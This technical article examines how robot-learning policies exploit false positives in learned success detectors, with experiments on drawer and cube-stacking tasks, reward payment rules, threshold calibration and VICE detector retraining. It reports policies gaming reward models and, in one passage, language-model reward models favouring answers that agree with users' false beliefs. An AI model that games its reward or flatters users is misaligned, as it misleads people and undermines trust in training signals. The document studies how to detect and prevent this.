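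The check used between 120 and 512 episodes in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A person could label the videos for the check in a few hours if each takes less than a minute. The number of episodes needed depends on how often the look-alike failure occurs. If it occurs in 1% of episodes, there is a 30% chance that a sample of 120 contains none, and even one or two would give a very uncertain mean.

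The physical trials show that the check can work with a small sample when the difference in scores is large. In the starting policy's 120 trials, Robometer gave the ten wrong-drawer failures a mean score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials. Luo and colleagues scored videos of these trials as a further test on real images.

### What a failure competes with

The stacking task shows why the choice of comparison matters. The arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave alone a nearby decoy cube, which was either blue or a slightly different red. In half of the demonstrations used to train the starting policy, the arm had stacked the decoy, so the policy hadn't learned to choose by colour.

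The policy mostly chose a cube by its position. In one scene with the near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position, and 78% did after the two cubes swapped places. In the other scene, the figures were 17% and 23%. Training could make this policy stack more reliably, but any preference for one position would also determine which cube it used. Stacks of the decoy therefore competed with stacks of the correct cube, so the right comparison was between the mean scores of those two outcomes.

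Robometer gave a stack a higher score if the cube came from the second position. When the near-red decoy was in that position, wrong stacks had a mean score of 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55. Luo and colleagues predicted that training on Robometer's scores would make wrong stacks more common. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%, while training on true success eliminated them.

With the same two cubes swapped, wrong stacks scored 0.52 and correct stacks 0.73. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would not increase, and they fell from 18% to zero. The mean score of all episodes was 0.34, so comparing wrong stacks with that mean would have given a false alarm. As on the drawer task, wrong-object failures scored above the overall mean but below the successes. These failures increased on the drawer task and disappeared here because they competed with different outcomes.

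In the last arrangement, the correct cube was in the first position, and training alternated between the near-red and blue decoys. The near-red decoy still scored higher than the correct cube, but the blue decoy scored only 0.17. A policy that could distinguish the decoys might have learned to stack the near-red one but not the blue one. This policy chose much the same position in both cases, so the relevant comparison was between the mean scores across both, about 0.45 for wrong stacks and 0.67 for correct ones. Luo and colleagues predicted no increase in wrong stacks, which again fell from 18% to zero.

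On a new task, one can swap the objects and see whether the policy follows the object or keeps going to the same place. It also helps to compare the scores of look-alike failures with those of successes and with the overall mean. If the failures score above both or below both, the two comparisons give the same prediction. If they score between the two, the prediction depends on which behaviours the policy can change separately.

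### How the predictions turned out

Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, including two of the repaired reward described below. They made seven of the predictions before training and two afterwards, both for Robometer on the drawer task. In the table, the competing mean covers all episodes for the drawer task and correct stacks for the stacking task. The last column gives the percentage-point change in wrong-object failures compared with training on a true reward.

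| Study | Mean score of wrong-object failures | Competing mean | Predicted increase? | Wrong-object failures before and after | Difference from true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer (predicted afterwards) | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
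| Drawer, other starting policy, Robometer (predicted afterwards) | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer, repaired reward | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, both decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
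| Stacking, repaired reward | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions were correct, but they aren't nine independent tests, because the studies share three starting policies and two tasks. The result with the swapped cubes is the most convincing, because the check correctly predicted opposite outcomes even though the robot, detector and training method stayed the same.

The check predicts the direction of a change better than its size. A gap of 0.07 in mean scores under Robometer's recipe and a gap of 0.29 under Robometer alone were each followed by a 9.2-point difference. Estimating the size requires the full KL formula and a rough idea of how much training will raise the reward. When Luo and colleagues used the increase that training had achieved, the formula gave a rise of 7.2 points in wrong-drawer failures for the first starting policy. The measured rise over eight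 runs was 10.2 points.

The formula was more accurate when training could change less. In separate experiments, Luo and colleagues kept the policy network fixed and trained only a small selector that chose among 24 noise inputs. Across 26 combinations of training run and decoy, the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89.

Some of those runs also reached the point where stronger optimisation reduces success. In one, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 drawer episodes, while failures from opening the wrong drawer rose from 8 to 54. Tracking the success rate would have exposed the problem in that run, but only after the policy had learned to open the wrong drawer most of the time.

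Comparing mean scores also works for language models. Shapira and colleagues compared the average scores that reward models gave to answers that agreed with a user's false belief and to answers that corrected it. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This test only selected among answers, so it didn't cover the new behaviour that training can create.

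### Scoring edited images

If the check shows a likely problem, the reward has to change. Luo and colleagues changed theirs so that wrong-object failures no longer looked like progress. After each simulated episode, they returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original position and left the robot and the named object where they were. They then rendered the eight camera frames again and gave them to Robometer with the same instruction.

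If the arm has opened the upper drawer, the edited images show that drawer where it started and the gripper empty, but they still show the middle drawer open if the arm has opened that one. On the starting policy's episodes, editing the images reduced the mean score for wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19 but barely changed the mean for successes, from 0.64 to 0.61.

Training on the edited images raised success on the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, similar to the results with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Their success rates were similar, at 18.3% and 17.5% respectively.

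Re-rendering the images might have changed the scores by itself, so Luo and colleagues also trained policies on re-rendered images in which no objects had been moved back. In the three stacking runs, wrong stacks rose from 26 to between 47 and 91 out of 128. In the one drawer run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 72 to 133 out of 512. Putting the objects back, rather than the re-rendering, therefore prevented the increase.

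### Other ways to change the reward

Several simpler fixes failed. Stopping training early limited the increase in wrong-drawer failures but also prevented most of the improvement in success. If the runs from the second starting policy had stopped after 10 of the 40 rounds, wrong-drawer failures would have risen by 0.7 points instead of 3.8, but success by only 1.1 points instead of 8.4.

Another idea was to score each video under both the correct instruction and one naming the upper drawer, then subtract the second score from the first. This made the ranking worse, because naming the upper drawer raised the scores of episodes that had opened the middle drawer. The average difference was −0.07 for successes and +0.02 for wrong-drawer failures, so training on this difference would have favoured the failures.

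Luo and colleagues also tried giving no reward if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. But the starting policy had moved another drawer at least that far in 85 of its 88 successes. Training under this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. A looser limit might have worked better, although someone would have to choose it for each task.

A small classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer episodes, 91 of them successes, did work. Most of the episodes came from policies that Luo and colleagues had trained earlier in the project, some of them on learned rewards, so the examples included failures that such training produces. Training the second policy further with the classifier's output as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying that output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result, so Robometer added no measurable benefit.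 The labels came from the simulator, but people could supply similar ones for a physical robot.

### Where the check can fail

The check covers only the failures that someone has thought to label. If the list includes wrong drawers but not half-open ones, half-open drawers are grouped with other failures, and the group's average hides their scores. Watching some of the highest-scoring failures before choosing the categories would reduce this risk.

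Like the KL formula, this check can't rule out failures that the starting policy never produces. Comparing means can also miss a type of failure that only occasionally scores very high. Repeating the check on a partly trained policy would help with both problems, but would require another few hundred labelled episodes each time.

Luo and colleagues tested two tasks in simulation, but only the drawer task in physical trials. In both tasks, the scene contained a similar object on which the robot could perform the same action. The check may work equally well on near-misses, such as a partly inserted memory module, but they didn't test this.

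The repair requires a simulator in which software can move objects and render the scene again. It would fail on tasks that require moving something the instruction doesn't mention, such as a box in front of the requested cup. The simulator also tracks the objects' positions, so for many tasks an engineer could program the true reward directly, which worked just as well on the drawer task. Editing the images is more useful when success is hard to define from positions, as when the task is to fold a cloth neatly.

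## Turning the detector's score into a reward

Luo and colleagues prevented exploitation in the drawer experiment by changing the images the detector scored. Changing how the score is converted into a reward can also help, because the conversion can determine whether a false positive gives the policy more reward than a success.

### One detector, several payment rules

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps. One policy leans the mug against the coaster at step 10 and leaves it there, a failure that the detector scores 0.6. Another policy puts the mug on the coaster at step 50 and leaves it there, which the detector scores 0.95. In both episodes, every earlier step scores 0.01.

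If the policy receives the score as its reward at every step, the leaning mug yields 90 × 0.6 = 54 and the real success yields 50 × 0.95 = 47.5. The policy therefore gets more reward for failing early than for succeeding late, even though the detector ranks the two outcomes correctly.

Taking the logarithm of the score makes this worse. The total reward is 10 × (−4.61) + 90 × (−0.51) = −92 for the failure and 50 × (−4.61) + 50 × (−0.05) = −233 for the success. Raising the score from 0.01 to 0.6 adds 4.1 to the reward per step, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.95 adds less than 0.5. In a longer episode, the success would overtake the failure after about 120 steps with the plain score, but after about 400 with the logarithm.

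| Payment rule | Leaning mug | Mug on coaster |
|---|---|---|
| Score at every step | 54 | 47.5 |
| Logarithm of the score at every step | −92 | −233 |
| Score at every step, episode ends above 0.9 | 54 | 0.95 |
| −1 per step, episode ends above 0.9 | −100 | −50 |
| 1 for every step above 0.9 | 0 | 50 |
| A single payment of 1 above 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Final score, paid once | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Change in score since the previous step | 0.59 | 0.94 |

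(The rows that pay the plain score leave out the 0.01s, which add at most 0.5.)

A threshold helps only if it lies between the failure's score and the success's score. With a threshold of 0.5, both policies receive the one-time reward, and if that reward loses 1% of its value with each step of delay, the failure earns 0.90 and the success earns 0.61. If the leaning mug scored 0.97, no threshold could accept the success and reject the failure.

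The logarithm has an advantage far from the goal, where the plain score is almost flat. An increase in the score from 0.001 to 0.01 raises the reward as much as one from 0.1 to 1, so the policy still gets a signal. SERL (Luo et al.) also uses this reward.

### "At every step" and "at least once"

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, explain what the logarithm asks for. If the score p is the probability that the goal holds at a given step, adding up log p rewards the policy for making the goal hold at every step. That suits balancing a pole, but a mug only has to reach the coaster once. For "at least once", they derive the value

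Q = log(p + (1 − p)e^Q′),

where Q′ is the value from the next step onwards. They tested both on a simulated arm that threw a block at a target. The average distance from the target was almost the same, but the block's closest approach was 0.25 with "at least once" and 0.36 with "every step". The probabilities came from a hand-written formula, so this test contained no detector errors.

With a learned detector, "at least once" can make waiting look as good as succeeding, because it treats each step as a separate chance of success. Ten steps beside a leaning mug that scores 0.6 give a probability of 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or 99.99%. Fu and colleagues also trained policies on a frozen classifier with both rules, and neither worked well. A four-legged robot that started 3 m from its goal finished 2.71 m away on average with "every step" and 3.93 m away with "at least once".

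### Ending the episode when the detector fires

Ending the episode at the first detection prevents the policy from collecting the same reward repeatedly. But if the policy also receives the score as a reward at each step, success ends those rewards, so it does better by staying just below the threshold. A penalty for each step creates the opposite problem, an incentive to end the episode early. In Robometer's published recipe, doing so on the wrong drawer could earn a higher total reward than succeeding.

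Checking every frame also creates more chances to end the episode by mistake. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) studies agents that track the stages of a task from noisy event detectors. A small chance of a false detection at each step adds up over time, and eventually the episode ends before the agent has finished. Judging only the final state of a fixed-length episode avoids these early stops, but the robot then has to leave the mug in place until the end.

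### Do false positives harm learning more than false negatives?

Stricter rules for granting reward reduce false positives but increase false negatives. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that this tradeoff is usually worthwhile. They studied agents that follow written instructions in three game environments: Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge; and a Minigrid task of touching objects in a set order.

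Their argument treats the detector's reward as a heuristic h(s), an estimate of how much task reward the agent can still get from state s. Earlier theory splits the gap between the best policy and the learned one into regret, which depends on the learning algorithm, and bias, which depends on h. The bias is at most a constant times

E*[Σ (βγ)ᵗ⁻¹(V*(sₜ) − h(sₜ))] + E_π[Σ γᵗ⁻¹(h(sₜ) − Ṽ*(sₜ))].

V* is the best achievable value, Ṽ* is the best achievable value when the reward includes the heuristic h, and β sets how much the heuristic counts. The first sum is over states that the best policy visits, and it grows when h is too low. The second is over states that the agent's own policy visits, and it grows when h is too high. The policy learns to visit overrated states more often, which can make the second sum grow further.

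The second sum can't be positive if h is "pessimistic", meaning that every state s has an action whose immediate reward plus the discounted h of the next state is at least h(s). Huang and colleagues prove that a single overestimate can break this condition, but a false negative can break it too. If h is correct in one state and wrongly zero in the only state that follows, the condition fails in the first state. The proof compares upper limits on the bias, and a higher limit doesn't mean that a policy does worse. It also assumes that the state alone shows whether the agent has followed an instruction. In the 2025 revision, this argument replaces one in which a reviewer had found a problem.

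The experiments are more persuasive. In one, Huang and colleagues gave agents perfect rewards for subgoals, then either removed a percentage of these rewards or added small false rewards at the same percentage of map locations. The false rewards lowered the final score more. But a map has far more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage produced far more false rewards than missing ones, which favours that result.

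In another test, agents had to leave three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. All of them received a bonus for exploring.

| Added reward for following instructions | Runs that reached the exit | Learning speed (area under the reward curve) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Correct | 100% | 0.608 |
| Also pays a little near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Pays for later steps before earlier ones are done | 16.7% | 0.051 |

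Huang and colleagues treat the first row as a detector that misses every success. On that reading, missing every success was much less harmful than rewarding near-misses or steps done in the wrong order. It was harmless only because the exploration bonus was enough to solve the task. With neither the bonus nor the added reward, no run reached the exit.

### BiMI

Huang and colleagues then tested learned rewards from two models. Pixl2R scores the latest frame, while ELLM- scores a change over several frames. Both use CLIP, a 2021 model that represents images and text as vectors, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the agent's behaviour and the instruction. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on about 80,000 examples each for Crafter and Minigrid and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge, including altered examples as hard negatives. They also tried X-CLIP, a video version,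 but it did no better.

Their replacement reward, BiMI (binary mutual information), is

r = max(1[score ≥ q] − p, 0).

The bracket is 1 if the score reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise, and p is the share of steps at which the detector accepted that instruction during the previous round of training. If the detector accepted it on 30% of steps, a new detection gives a reward of 0.7. The agent receives this reward once and moves on to the next instruction, whereas the original models kept giving reward until the total reached 2.

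The table gives the results for Pixl2R. The score measures how reliably the agent completes the subtasks, and higher is better.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Single payment above the threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
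| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

On Minigrid, most of the improvement came from the threshold and the one-time reward. Subtracting p improved results further on Minigrid but worsened them in Crafter, where the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking to survive. BiMI combined with the exploration bonus clearly beat the bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge. With ELLM-, BiMI again helped on Minigrid and hurt in Crafter.

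In Crafter, the ELLM- detector had a precision of 98% on held-out examples, yet agents trained with its rewards scored 10.8, compared with 16.8 for agents trained without them. Huang and colleagues blame false positives in unfamiliar states. But they also report that the fixed list of instructions hindered the agent, for example by not covering what to do when a zombie attacked, so false positives may explain only part of the drop.

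### Later evidence

Suppose a detector makes random errors, accepting a share t of successes and a share f of failures. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) use a simplified model of language-model training to prove that the policy improves whenever J = t − f is positive, and that the errors then affect only how fast it improves. False positives and false negatives both reduce J, so this model gives no strong reason to worry about one more than the other.

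Experiments with random errors found small differences between the effects of false negatives and false positives. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' programming model reached 16.0% accuracy when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. Without errors, it reached 20.8%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) measured a peak test reward of 0.896 with 50% false negatives and 5% false positives, and 0.878 with the rates swapped. According to the paper, such gaps don't establish that one type of error is generally preferable.

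When successes are rare, a detector with equal false positive and false negative rates will also produce far more false positives than false negatives. If 1% of steps are successes and both rates are 20%, every 500 steps will contain about 99 false positives and one false negative. This may partly explain why false positives did more harm in the random-error test of *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*.

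The difference is much larger when the policy can learn to produce the error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Rejecting correct answers in a common format only delayed learning, because the models switched to another format. Accepting wrong answers that were close to the right one stopped progress early. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so the models had nothing left to learn from. Accepting any answer that contained the word "python" reduced accuracy to almost zero, even though few answers contained the word at first.

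False negatives can be just as damaging for robot policies. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) trained a simulated arm with detectors that differed mainly in how many successes they recognised. With one that recognised 70% to 80% of successes and accepted 10% to 20% of failures, the arm's success rate stayed near 50% for 200 updates. With another that recognised about 98% of successes, it rose from 55% to 70% over about 300 updates, even as the detector's false-positive rate rose from 8% to 30%. The arm's success rate then fell as the detector's precision dropped. The first detector had learned from one policy's attempts and the second from two policies' attempts, so the first may have consistently missed the kinds of success that an improving policy produces.

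Later work therefore supports Huang and colleagues when the policy can find and repeat a false positive, but it doesn't show that avoiding one false positive justifies any number of missed successes. None of these later studies tested BiMI.

### Setting the threshold from labelled failures

In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model that gave plain yes-or-no verdicts on robot attempts labelled too many failures as successes. Counting an attempt as a success only when the probability of "yes" was above 0.8 substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

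Labelled failures allow a more exact choice:

1. Collect failed episodes that the detector didn't train on, preferably from the current policy.
2. Record each episode's highest score if any frame can trigger the reward, or its final score if only the last frame counts.
3. Sort these scores. With 99 failures and a target false-positive rate of 5%, set the threshold at the 95th lowest and accept only scores above it.
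4. Check how many real successes pass.

If a new failure comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked together. It passes only if it ranks in the top five, so its chance of passing is at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of 99. A 1% target needs at least 99 failures. With exactly 99, the threshold is their highest score.

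Huang and colleagues instead calibrate the threshold on successes, which controls how many successes the detector misses but doesn't guarantee how many failures it accepts. Their pseudocode sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the success scores, which would reject about 90% of successes. Accepting 90% requires the 10th percentile. Their detectors recognised 95% to 98% of successes, which suggests that the pseudocode contains a mistake.

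If the threshold rejects too many successes, it has to be set to balance accepting successes against rejecting failures. Li and colleagues show that a higher threshold gives a more reliable reward when it lowers the false positive rate f by more than it lowers the true positive rate t, provided t stays high enough for learning. For example, if a higher threshold lowers t from 95% to 85% and f from 20% to 5%, J = t − f rises from 0.75 to 0.80. For a policy that succeeds in one attempt in ten, precision rises from 35% to 65%.

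The 5% guarantee holds only while new failures resemble those used for calibration, and training can produce failures that don't. Repeating the calibration with recent failures shows whether the false-positive rate has risen. If some failures now outscore most successes, raising the threshold will no longer help.

### Requiring several positive frames in a row

If a detector wrongly accepts 1% of frames at random, requiring three accepted frames in a row cuts the share of failed 100-frame episodes that earn a reward from 63% to about 0.01%. This rule misses few real successes that last, but if the detector accepts 95% of success frames, a success visible for only three frames earns the reward 86% of the time.

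Requiring several frames above the threshold does little against a false positive that the policy can hold. If the leaning mug keeps scoring above the threshold, the reward just arrives two steps later. The rule filters out brief false positives, but a policy has trouble exploiting those anyway, and the rule may teach it to hold a misleading pose for longer.

For a task with a lasting result, a sensible default is to let the arm release the object and move away, then give a single reward if the score is above a calibrated threshold. This reward is sparse, but demonstrations or a pretrained policy can supply the first successes, as demonstrations did for Johannsmeier and Narang. If that isn't enough, rewarding the change in score gives feedback during the task without rewarding the robot for waiting. Moving back and forth earns no net reward either, because the gains and losses cancel.

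## Retraining the detector with the policy's visited states as failures

Once a policy has found a failure that outscores most real successes, any threshold high enough to reject that failure also rejects most of the successes, so the detector itself has to change. Variational inverse control with events (VICE), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, continually retrains the detector during policy training. It uses every state the policy visits as an example of failure, so nobody has to collect failures beforehand or check what the policy did.

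### The VICE loop

1. Someone supplies examples of success, such as photographs of the mug on the coaster.
2. The current policy attempts the task, and the software stores every state it visits.
3. The software labels all of these states "failure", including any real successes among them, and refits the detector to tell them apart from the examples.
4. The reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy using the new detector's scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

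Most of the failure labels are correct early on, because an untrained policy rarely succeeds.

Suppose each refit uses 1,000 success photographs and 1,000 visited states. In 100 of the photographs, the mug stands close to the coaster's edge, and at first the detector can't distinguish these from images of a mug leaning against the edge. Training then pushes the scores of both kinds of image towards the fraction of the combined group that is labelled "success". If the policy has leaned the mug in only 3 of the visited states, that fraction is 100/103. A leaning mug therefore scores about 0.97, and the policy learns to lean the mug more often.

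When leaning mugs make up 100 of the visited states, their score falls to 100/200, or 0.5, and when they make up 400, it falls to 0.2. Photographs of a mug in the middle of the coaster still score near 1, so the policy now gets a higher score for succeeding than for leaning the mug. By this point the group contains enough failures that the network can substantially reduce its loss by learning to tell leaning mugs from standing ones. It then scores leaning mugs close to 0 and mugs standing near the edge close to 1 again.

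The amount of correction therefore depends on how much the policy exploits the mistake, ranging from a few failure examples for a false positive it rarely reaches to hundreds for one it reaches constantly.

### The best possible score

Let p₊(s) be the share of success examples that show state s, and pπ(s) the share of the policy's visited states that are s. (For continuous states, both are probability densities.) If training uses equal numbers of examples and visited states, a score of g for state s contributes

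−p₊(s) log g − pπ(s) log(1 − g)

to the loss. This is lowest when p₊(s)/g = pπ(s)/(1 − g), so the best score is

g*(s) = p₊(s) / (p₊(s) + pπ(s)).

With k visited states for every example, pπ(s) in this formula becomes k × pπ(s).

| State | Share of examples | Share of visited states | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug in the middle of the coaster | 20% | 0% | 1 |
| Same | 20% | 5% | 0.8 |
| Same | 20% | 20% | 0.5 |
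| Same | 20% | 60% | 0.25 |
| Mug leaning against the edge | 0% | 1% | 0 |
| Mug wedged under the gripper | 0% | 0% | Undefined |

If a visited state is absent from the examples, its score goes to 0, however rarely the policy visits it. Real successes also lose score. A successful state that makes up 20% of the examples falls from 1 to 0.5 as the policy comes to spend 20% of its time there. It still scores higher than the failures, but a fixed threshold such as 0.85 would reject it. Several later methods try to fix this problem. If the policy spends 60% of its time in that state, other kinds of success in the examples score higher, which pushes the policy to vary how it succeeds.

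The formula gives no score for a state that is not among the examples and that the policy never visits, because both densities are zero. The network still outputs a number for that state, and nothing in the training data makes the number low.

### The detector in VICE

Fu and colleagues use a classifier that judges a state and an action together:

D(s, a) = e^f(s,a) / (e^f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy chooses action a in state s. The policy network supplies this number, so the detector only has to learn f. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to

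f(s, a) − log π(a|s).

For example, if e^f is 0.5 for two actions, the one the policy chooses half the time earns log(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the one it chooses only 5% of the time earns log(0.5/0.05) = 2.3. The second term therefore rewards actions the policy rarely chooses, which keeps the policy from settling on one behaviour too early.

VICE adapts this form from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's full demonstrations, but VICE needs only the outcomes. When the policy's behaviour matches the examples, D is 0.5 everywhere and can no longer rank states and actions. According to the theory, f still can, because by then it has recovered log p(e = 1|s, a), the log probability of the "event", here success.

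This result relies on an approximation. The formula for D accounts for how often the policy chooses each action but not how often it reaches each state, and the failure examples depend on both. Fu and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the failure examples are biased for this reason. If p₊(s, a) is the density of the success examples, the best value of e^f is p₊(s, a)/pπ(s). This value falls as the policy visits the state more often, so including the action probability in D doesn't stop real successes from losing score.

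The loop resembles a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. In VICE, the policy replaces the image generator and the detector replaces the second network. Singh says the process continues until the policy's states are indistinguishable from the user's examples. An image generator can produce any picture directly, but a robot has to move through other states to reach the goal. If the software labels all of these states as failures, as in the published pseudocode, the detector can always recognise some of them because the mug hasn't arrived yet.

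### The 2018 experiments

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks: moving a point through a small maze, making a four-legged "ant" crawl to a goal 3 m away, and pushing a cylinder to a target with a robot arm. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the same success examples and an equal number of states from a random policy, then froze it. They also trained policies on a true reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs when policies were rewarded for being at the goal at every step.

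| Task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The ant barely approached its goal with the frozen classifier but covered most of the distance with VICE. The pusher's final distance fell by almost two thirds. On the maze, results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance. Rewarding the policy for reaching the goal at least once gave similar results for VICE.

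These figures measure task performance, not false positives. VICE did better than the true reward on the ant and pusher tasks, although the true reward has no false positives. At least part of VICE's advantage must therefore come from giving the policy more guidance on the way to the goal. The final distances also can't show whether the frozen classifier failed because the policy exploited it or because its reward was flat.

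The comparison also used a weak frozen classifier. Its failure examples came from a random policy, so they included few near-misses of the kind an operator would stage for a memory-module detector. The experiments show that retraining on visited states is better than using random failures once, but not that it's better than using a carefully chosen set of hard negatives.

Singh gives more direct evidence about false positives, but only as a demonstration. On the pushing task where a peculiar arm movement had fooled a frozen classifier, VICE's scores closely tracked actual success and the robot completed the task. Singh doesn't report how often the VICE detector was wrong.

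### Using old experience

The original VICE learns on-policy. In the ant and pusher experiments, it ran for 1,000 rounds of 10,000 steps each, far too many for a physical robot. It also needs an action with every success example, which a photograph doesn't provide.

Singh and colleagues made two changes for their off-policy version. First, they draw the failure examples at random from the replay buffer, which contains states from all the policies so far. In principle, each state should be weighted by how often the current policy would visit it, but earlier work had found that this weighting could be left out. Second, the success photographs come without actions, so they have the current policy choose them. After every 1,000 steps, they train the detector briefly, usually for 10 updates on batches of 256, and then use its output f as the reward.

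Drawing failure examples from the whole buffer keeps old false positives in the training data but makes the detector slower to correct new ones. Suppose the policy leans the mug for 100 steps early in the 6,200-step mug experiment and then stops. Those states still make up 1.6% of the failure examples at the end. But if the policy finds a new false positive after 6,000 steps and spends the next 250 steps there, those states make up only 4% of the buffer. If the detector trained only on the latest 250 steps, they would make up all of its failure examples.

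On the physical robot, Singh and colleagues gave the detector 80 photographs of success for each task and tested each trained policy 10 times. Off-policy VICE succeeded in 100% of trials at draping a cloth, 60% at putting a book on a shelf and 0% at pushing a mug. The plain classifier failed every trial on all three tasks, while VICE combined with a few dozen labels from a person succeeded in every trial.

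Singh and colleagues say that VICE usually needs many success examples to avoid overfitting, sometimes several thousand. With only 80, a network can memorise the photographs and reject every other image, including real successes that look slightly different. The small number of examples probably doesn't fully explain the mug result, because the same method solved a simulated mug task in all five runs with just 10 examples. Real images may vary more than simulated ones in ways that don't matter to the task.

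Luo and colleagues included VICE as a reward option in SERL, their 2024 software package, but none of the policies they reported used it. The circuit-board task used a hand-written reward, and the cable-routing task and the task of moving an object between bins used an ordinary classifier. The policies succeeded in all 100 trials of each task, but those results are not evidence for VICE.

### A similar loop for a large policy

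Zhu and Wang (2026), in *TAD*, applied a similar loop to a 7-billion-parameter policy controlling a simulated robot arm, which had to put an object on a plate. The detector's positive examples were 12,800 records of the arm's joint positions from a better "teacher" policy, rather than photographs of success. These records covered the teacher's whole attempts, so a high score meant that the arm was moving like the teacher, not that it had finished the task.

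The detector was a small network that received eight joint positions. After each round of 256 attempts, it trained on the teacher's records and the policy's last four rounds. Its target was 0.9 for the teacher and 0.1 for the policy instead of 1 and 0. With those targets, the best score becomes

(0.9p₊ + 0.1pπ) / (p₊ + pπ),

which always lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The reward, log D − log(1 − D), then stays between about −2.2 and 2.2, so a refit can't produce extreme rewards as long as the network stays close to this optimum.

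The object reached the plate at some point in 76.6% of test episodes, up from 26.2%, and was still there at the end in 58.6%, up from 20.3%. The simulator measured both, so the improvement was real. Training took 300 rounds, or 76,800 attempts. Zhu and Wang didn't repeat it to see how much the result varied.

In an early failed attempt, the detector also received the policy's actions. Within a few steps it could distinguish the policy from the teacher with almost 99.8% accuracy, but the policy didn't improve. Near-perfect accuracy means that the policy's behaviour and the teacher's barely overlap, so under the formula almost everything the policy does scores close to 0. That version used −log(1 − D) as the reward, which is also close to 0 for those scores, so the policy probably had little to learn from.

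Weaker detector training kept accuracy at 70% to 80% but didn't help either. Success rose only in a run with a much higher policy learning rate, and it rose further when the policy trained four times on each batch instead of once. These runs differed in several settings, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. Still, they show that detector accuracy is a poor measure of policy learning in this kind of loop, since accuracy falls towards 50% if the loop works perfectly.

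The eight joint positions also don't include the object. If the arm copied the teacher's movements with an empty gripper, the detector couldn't learn to lower the score, no matter how many such attempts it trained on, because retraining can correct only mistakes that are visible in the detector's input. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a general version of this problem, in which the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other and settle on exploitation that is harder to see.

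### Late corrections and returning mistakes

Retraining on visited states corrects a mistake only after the policy has made it. In the ant and pusher experiments, the policy could collect up to 10,000 steps of experience before the next refit. The delay does little harm in simulation, but a physical robot might spend that time forcing a memory module into the wrong slot. An operator can stage that failure and train the detector to reject it before the robot tries it.

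Each refit of the detector also changes the reward. An off-policy algorithm learns to predict future reward, so the change makes some of its predictions wrong. Recomputing the stored rewards, as Singh and colleagues do, gives the algorithm the right targets, but it still needs time to correct its predictions. Zhu and Wang score each batch once, before refitting, and keep those rewards while the policy trains on that batch, so the reward doesn't change in the middle of an update.

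Scores from different retraining rounds aren't comparable. A falling average may mean that retraining has corrected a false positive, or that the policy now succeeds so often that the detector has started classifying successes as failures. An engineer can't tell which from the reward curve.

For the same reason, the engineer has to recalibrate any threshold after every refit. Wan and colleagues point to methods that recalibrate continuously, but these guarantee the chosen error rate only in the long run.

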